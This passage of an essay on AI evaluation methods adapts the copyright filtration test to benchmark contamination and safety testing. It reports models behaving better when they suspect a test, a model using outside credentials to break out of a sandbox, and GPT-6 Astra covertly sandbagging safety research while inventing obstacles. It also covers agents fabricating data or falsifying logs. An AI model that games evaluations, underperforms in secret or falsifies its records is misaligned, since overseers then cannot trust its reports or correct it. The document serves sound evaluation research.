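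The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, although they ranked the statements within a series correctly about 97% of the time. A model with only general training scored 10%. Each measured preference came from 20 comparisons, so chance alone would produce some inconsistencies. The models were less coherent on subjects further from their safety training. Lazar suspects that the character a model acquires in that training may not carry over to such subjects, but hasn't tested this yet.

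### When good behavior depends on the look of a test

A model may also recognize that it is, or may be, in a test, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Test scenarios often share distinctive features, such as an invented company and a convenient opportunity to misbehave. If a model behaves well only when it detects these features, its good behavior is a surface pattern. Rewording the scenario won't reveal this if every version still looks like a test.

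Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test scenarios but only 5% of its real work, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.4%, while users will experience a rate of 9.5%.

The 96% comes from a real evaluation. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed this or behaved differently because of it, but evaluators have very few other cases for comparison. At that rate, only 20 of 500 scenarios would be free of such suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misbehavior when it doesn't suspect a test could be almost 14%.

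Anthropic's own tests of the finished model are also hard to interpret. Help Net Security described them in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The model worked in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to confine it, and used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low. But it also said that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

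The drop from 39% to 3.1% could come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. If Opus 5.5 is among the models that voiced less suspicion, its similar result is some evidence that a model can get a low rate without suspecting a test as often. The evidence is weak because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

A model that voices suspicion in 20% of tests may have recognized only those tests, or it may have recognized all of them and usually not mentioned it. Silence is also becoming weaker evidence that a model didn't recognize a test, since Mythos 5.2 needs written reasoning less than earlier Claude models did. Voiced suspicion can also overstate the problem, because a model may mention the possibility of a test out of habit, even in real work, and then do what it would have done anyway.

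Comparing runs where a model voiced suspicion with runs where it didn't can't show whether the suspicion changed its behavior, because the most contrived scenarios may provoke the most suspicion and also be the easiest to handle well. A better experiment would give the model the same task with and without the feature that might change its behavior.

### The same task with a different purpose

OpenAI ran a similar experiment, but it varied the stated purpose of the work, not whether the situation looked like a test. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Astra completed about 10% of the graded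 items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description.

The tasks were matched, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, which is further evidence that the safety description didn't make the tasks harder. Testing Astra only on work described as safety research would underestimate by more than a third how much of this coding it could do.

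But the purpose of a task isn't always a surface detail. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the research, such as teaching models to evade monitors, could reasonably raise such doubts. OpenAI said that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Astra instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

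A test that only asked Astra for its moral views could easily have missed this, because its doubts may have been reasonable and the fault was in how it acted on them. Its score on the safety tasks wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since a model that completes 10% of a difficult set of tasks may be unable to complete more.

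## Criteria for evaluations drawn from the copyright test

In *Altai*, the court described a program at several levels of generality, removed what copyright doesn't protect, and compared what was left. An evaluator can adapt this procedure to decide what a model's test score is evidence of. The version below is a proposal assembled from published parts. Nobody appears to have applied the copyright test to evaluations of AI capabilities or safety, but several groups have automated parts of it for copyright questions.

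### Tools that automate parts of the test

In *COPYBENCH*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measure how much language models copy from copyrighted fiction. To check for literal copying, they give a model 200 words from one of 16 books and compare its continuation with the book's next 50 words. To check for looser copying, they ask the model for an original story that starts like an event in one of 118 books. Programs count how many of the book's main events and characters appear in the story. Human annotators mostly agreed with the counts, more closely for characters than for events.

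Blocking runs of words taken from the books to prevent copying reduced literal copying but not the copying of events and characters. Word filters miss semantic duplicates of test questions for the same reason. CopyBench also scores how well a model recalls facts from the books, which it treats as a useful ability. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 copied literally in 10.5% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the 8-billion-parameter version, but it also scored much higher on fact recall, with 40.0 out of 100 compared with 18.6.

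CopyBench automates only the comparison, and its count gives a stock event as much weight as an original one. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) automates all three steps for images. One model describes elements such as composition, color and theme, and another removes the generic or functional ones. Three copies of GPT-4o then score the similarity of what remains, exchange scores and reasons for up to five rounds, and pass the result to a model that acts as the final judge. The method did about as well as the best existing detectors in tests that mostly used pairs of images people had rated for similarity. Those ratings aren't court rulings, and CopyJudge doesn't check whether the image generator had access to the original.

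Other projects contribute smaller parts of an evaluation. Hacohen and colleagues proposed measuring how generic an element is, and *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to score how far a text's characters, plot and themes are stock elements. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) measures whether particular training decisions substantially affected what a model memorized. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes a test of whether machine-generated works are distinctive as a group. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) defines copyright protection for generative models mathematically, but it takes as given the line between ideas and expression, which is what an evaluator most needs to find.

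### The steps

| Step | In a copyright case | In an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Describe the plaintiff's work at several levels | State the claimed ability at several levels |
| Filtration | Remove what copyright doesn't protect | Remove items that recall or a simple shortcut would explain |
| Comparison | Compare the rest with the defendant's work | Compare results on original, altered and distant cases |
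| Dispute | Hear each side's account | Let a critic propose a cheaper explanation |

For *abstraction*, the evaluator writes down a series of claims, from narrow to broad. For a coding model, the claims might be that it can solve these particular 200 tasks, that it can solve short Python tasks of the same types, and that it can write any short program that someone describes clearly. The evidence may support one claim but not the next. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses an existing framework that also starts from the claim, then checks whether a test measures the property in question and covers all its relevant aspects.

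*Filtration* removes an item if the training data contains it or a paraphrase of it, if a fixed template can solve it without using the details, or if it has only one sensible answer. For example, nearly everyone asked for a function called `is_even(n)` writes `return n % 2 == 0`. If a model writes that line, its answer is weak evidence of programming ability and, even though it matches the training data, weak evidence of recall.

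The evaluator also has to decide how closely a model's answer must resemble a training text to suggest recall. Haviv and colleagues explain that copyright protection ranges from "thin", which protects mostly factual or functional works only against near-identical copying, to "thick", which extends to a novel's characters and structure. Similarly, two ten-line sorting programs would have to match almost exactly to suggest recall, while a 500-line program could suggest it by sharing an odd structure with a training example. Courts also filter a work as of the date of the alleged infringement, because an original element can later become an industry standard. Evaluators should likewise repeat their search for each new model, since an obscure task may have hundreds of published solutions a year later.

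For *comparison*, the evaluator gives the model altered versions of the remaining items, including contrast versions, and then cases from further away.

In the last step, someone who doubts the finding proposes a simpler explanation, much as each side in a copyright case would submit its simplest program under the measure that Scheffler and colleagues propose. For example, the critic could submit a short program that matches keywords to a dozen standard algorithms, and use it to predict which new tasks the model will solve. "The model memorized everything" wouldn't qualify, because it is compatible with any result and so can't be used to predict which tasks the model will solve.

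Safety engineers already work this way. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and a *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater, changed the argument or the system to address it, or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

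When an argument is clear, critics also know what they need to show. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need to be as good at stealth as the best people and also aware of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. A critic can defeat the argument by showing that a model could do such harm without one of them, or that Gemini has both.

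The critic should be independent of the developer. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company and asks them to publish any disagreement with a report's key claims. Full review is mandatory only in some cases, such as when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

### A worked example: 200 coding tasks

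In an example with invented numbers, a model solves 160 of 200 short coding tasks. The evaluator finds semantic duplicates of 80 tasks in the training data, and a template program solves 20 others. Each of the remaining tasks has more than one sensible answer.

| Tasks | Number | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| With a semantic duplicate | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Solvable by a template | 20 | 19 | 95% |
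| Remaining | 100 | 69 | 69% |
| Remaining, solved in both original and contrast form | 100 | 48 | 48% |

The 80% estimates how often the model will succeed on a similar mix of tasks, including familiar ones. A company whose work looks like the benchmark may need only that figure. The 69% is evidence that the model can solve many tasks of these types when the data the evaluator searched contains no ready-made answer. With 100 tasks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 77%. The search may have missed some duplicates, and success on these types of tasks doesn't show that the ability carries over to others.

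For the contrast form, the evaluator makes a small change to each task. "Add the three largest numbers" might become "add the three largest different numbers", which changes the right answer for the list [9, 9, 7, 5] from 25 to 21. The model solves both forms of 48 tasks, which is the best evidence in the table that it follows the description and doesn't just reproduce a familiar program. The interval for this result is about 38% to 58%.

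But the fall from 69% to 48% does not measure memorization, because a model that solved each task 69% of the time, with independent errors, would solve both members of a pair 0.69² = 48% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs the usual baseline of asking the original questions twice. If the model solves 62% of the originals both times, chance accounts for seven points of the 21-point fall and the change in the task for about 14.

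The model solved 91% of the 100 tasks that the evaluator removed and 69% of the rest. That 22-point gap doesn't measure contamination, because easier tasks are more likely to have duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for CodeForces. *Excess Separability* suggests estimating a task's difficulty from how many reference models solve it, choosing models that predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data. If those models solve 85% of the removed tasks and 63% of the rest, difficulty can explain the whole gap. If they solve 70% of each group, exposure is a better explanation.

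*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* reports that most benchmarks it examined had no clean reference models. In a larger set of 69 models, the clean models were few, old and weak, and the estimated effect of contamination on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how the researchers weighted the questions. Changing how questions were matched also reversed a result in *Know2Guess* (2026). Qwen3.5 scored 8.6 points higher on questions with a high risk of contamination than on low-risk ones when the researchers matched them by subject, but 10.2 points lower when they matched them by the benchmark's own zones.

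Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, offer a better method to developers, who control the training data. The developer deliberately adds some test items at known rates and uses them to learn what memorization looks like in that model. For each item *i*, let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the estimated probability that the model trained on it, *q<sub>i</sub>* the estimated probability that the model would have solved it anyway, and *y<sub>i</sub>* the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The corrected score is

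$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i q_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\right].$$

In the invented example, *p* is 1 for the 100 removed tasks and 0 for the others. If the model would have solved 80 of the removed tasks anyway, the corrected score is (80 + 69)/200, or 74.5%. The 69% score is right for the whole test only if the model would have solved the removed tasks at the same rate as the rest.

Ten known items were enough to calibrate simple estimates of *p*, but estimates of *q* needed much more data. When an item had appeared only once, the detectors ranked it above a clean item 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had appeared 64 times or more, they did so at least 98% of the time. Wei and colleagues tested the method on exact copies, so it may work less well for paraphrases.

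### A worked example: an honest log

This second example also uses invented numbers. An AI agent runs a company's nightly backups and can edit the log. In 300 test scenarios, a backup fails and someone wants the log to show that it worked. The agent leaves a truthful log in 294 of them, or 98%.

The narrowest claim is that the agent refuses when someone asks it to "falsify the log". A broader claim is that it keeps backup logs truthful under pressure, and the broadest is that it keeps truthful records of any work. The evaluator removes 180 scenarios that closely resemble the agent's safety training and 60 that contain an obvious cue such as the word "falsify". The agent passed all 240. In the remaining 60 scenarios, it falsified six logs. Removing the 240 scenarios therefore raises its failure rate from 2% to 10%, and the interval around the 10% is about 5% to 20%.

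The evaluator must also remove any scenario where the agent had no opportunity to misbehave. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) acknowledges that its agents couldn't reach their logs, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have tampered with them. The paper proposes giving agents a writable log of their own actions and measuring whether they edit it.

In the contrast version, the log's times are wrong because the clock was an hour off, and company rules allow a clearly marked correction. An agent that has learned never to touch a log passes every original scenario but fails this one. Suppose the tested agent handles both versions properly in only 36 of the 60 pairs. This 60% result shows that the agent often fails to distinguish correcting a record from falsifying it, but it isn't a safety rate, because many of the other 24 pairs may involve harmless refusals.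 As *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues, a safe agent usually does the task within its authority, and a test that scores only refusals can't measure this.

These evaluations also need to control for pressure, the equivalent of difficulty. *AgentDecept* (2026) pairs 477 scenarios that put agents under pressure with matched versions that don't, and compares what the agents report with what they did. Deception was concentrated in scenarios with orders from authority or corrupted tools and files. If the 240 familiar scenarios involved a polite request and the other 60 an angry executive, the rise from no failures to 10% might be due entirely to pressure rather than familiarity.

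The evaluator also has to define the misconduct precisely. In one task from *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), agents had to write a research report from missing or inadequate data. When the researchers removed instructions that forbade the agents to stop or report failure, the share that made up data hardly changed, from 57.1% to 55.6%, but the share that did so without disclosing it fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. A test that counted made-up data without checking for disclosure would have missed the effect of those instructions on honesty.

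Finally, the evaluator tries distant cases that were kept out of training, such as laboratory notebooks, expense reports and the agent's record of its own actions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) follows this rule with AI agents that develop safety methods. The agents try to improve scores on three to five benchmarks and never see another that tests generalization. If the backup agent is truthful in only 28 of 40 distant cases, the evidence supports a claim about backup logs, with a failure rate of perhaps one in ten in unfamiliar scenarios, but not a claim about truthful records in general. Even then, a second safety test is worthwhile, because *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks rank the same models in contradictory orders.

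### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference is that an evaluator wants the part a court filters out. In *Baker v. Selden*, the court set aside the bookkeeping system to protect the book's wording, whereas an evaluator sets aside the wording to find out whether the model learned the system. *Fair Learning*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, observes that people and machines often copy expression only to learn the ideas in it. An evaluator therefore can't adopt a court's list of things to remove. A court discards an efficient design because anyone might arrive at it, but a model that works out the efficient design has shown the ability an evaluator is looking for. An evaluator can still use the court's reasoning about evidence, which is that a resemblance or a success means little if it would have occurred anyway.

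Access is also much less informative for models than for songwriters. Many songwriters could never have heard a particular song, but a model trained on much of the public web has had access to nearly everything on it. Every MBPP exercise had a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, so removing all exercises with duplicates would leave the benchmark empty. Evaluators can instead grade exposure by the number and closeness of the duplicates, write new tasks, or, if they control training, measure counterfactual memorization.

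Courts must also find for one party, whereas evaluators estimate a degree and can report 48% without ruling that the model has or lacks the ability. In a lawsuit, each side has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case, but many evaluations are run by the developer of the model being tested. The step that brings in a critic is meant to supply an opponent, but it works only if the critic has enough access to test an explanation.

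### Different burdens of proof

How much evidence to demand depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a precaution costs *c* if it turns out to be unnecessary, and going without it costs *h* if the danger is real. Taking the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above

$$\frac{c}{c+h}.$$

If *h* is 100 times *c*, this threshold is about 1%. For both dangerous abilities and safety behavior, the developer should therefore have to show that the risk is low, but the two require different evidence.

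| Claim | What the developer should show | Do familiar items count? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a useful ability | It works over the advertised range | Yes, if users' tasks are equally familiar |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | It fails even when skilled people try to bring the ability out | Yes, any success counts against the claim |
| The model has a safety behavior | It behaves well in situations unlike its training | Very little |

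Correct instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whether the model worked them out or memorized them, so an evaluator should not exclude contaminated items from a test of dangerous knowledge. But knowledge is only part of the risk, because a model may know something hazardous and still refuse to provide it. *FUSE* (2026) therefore reports knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of the answers separately.

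Whether a model relies on recall still matters for judging how far the danger extends. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that can substitute for scarce experts in developing novel ones. A model might reach the first by recalling published information, but reaching the second requires solving new problems. For both, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and automation could plausibly be a substantial cause.

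It is getting harder to show that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said ruling this out required more subjective judgments than it would like. It had therefore committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage from models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without waiting for proof that one had crossed the threshold.

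A safety behavior gives assurance only if it transfers, because the situations that matter most are often untested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a safety claim has to survive severe tests, and that the 0.1% of cases a model fails are more informative than its 99.9% score. Even if the backup agent had passed all 60 unfamiliar scenarios, its true failure rate could have been almost 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the agent would have to complete, without a failure, about 3,000 independent scenarios representative of the situations it will meet.

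### Whether filtration discards real learning

One objection to filtration is that it penalizes models for learning. People learn to program by studying examples, and teachers don't remove an exam question because the textbook contained a similar one. Haviv and colleagues cite theoretical results in which some memorization is necessary for learning, and CopyBench found that the larger Llama model copied more and showed more knowledge. If an evaluator removes every task whose algorithm appears in the training data, almost nothing taught in a computer science course will remain.

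Courts face the same problem with original works made of familiar parts, and they address it by protecting the arrangement. Hong's *Top Gun and all that jazz* describes a January 2026 ruling, *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp.*, in which the Ninth Circuit strictly filtered out unprotectable elements and showed how limited claims to an arrangement are. An evaluator can be more generous and should keep a task that combines familiar steps in a new way, because choosing and ordering the steps may be the ability being tested.

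The main reply to the objection is that removing an item doesn't count it as a failure. The model may well have learned the general rule from the duplicate, but the evaluator can't tell this from its success on that item. The evaluator can also bring removed items back in contrast form, by changing what they require. If the model in the coding example solves 60 of the 80 duplicated tasks after this change, those successes are good evidence that it learned something general from the duplicates.

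This reply is weaker when the ordinary uses of an ability are familiar almost by definition. Most office programming consists of variations on published examples, so the tasks that remain after filtering may be odd ones that few users need. The 48% would then underestimate how useful the model is at work, and the 80% would be the better guide. Researchers also disagree about what to remove. Wei and colleagues treat any benefit to other test items as part of generalization and don't correct for it, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues would count some of it as shallow generalization. Which approach to use depends on the range of tasks the claim covers.
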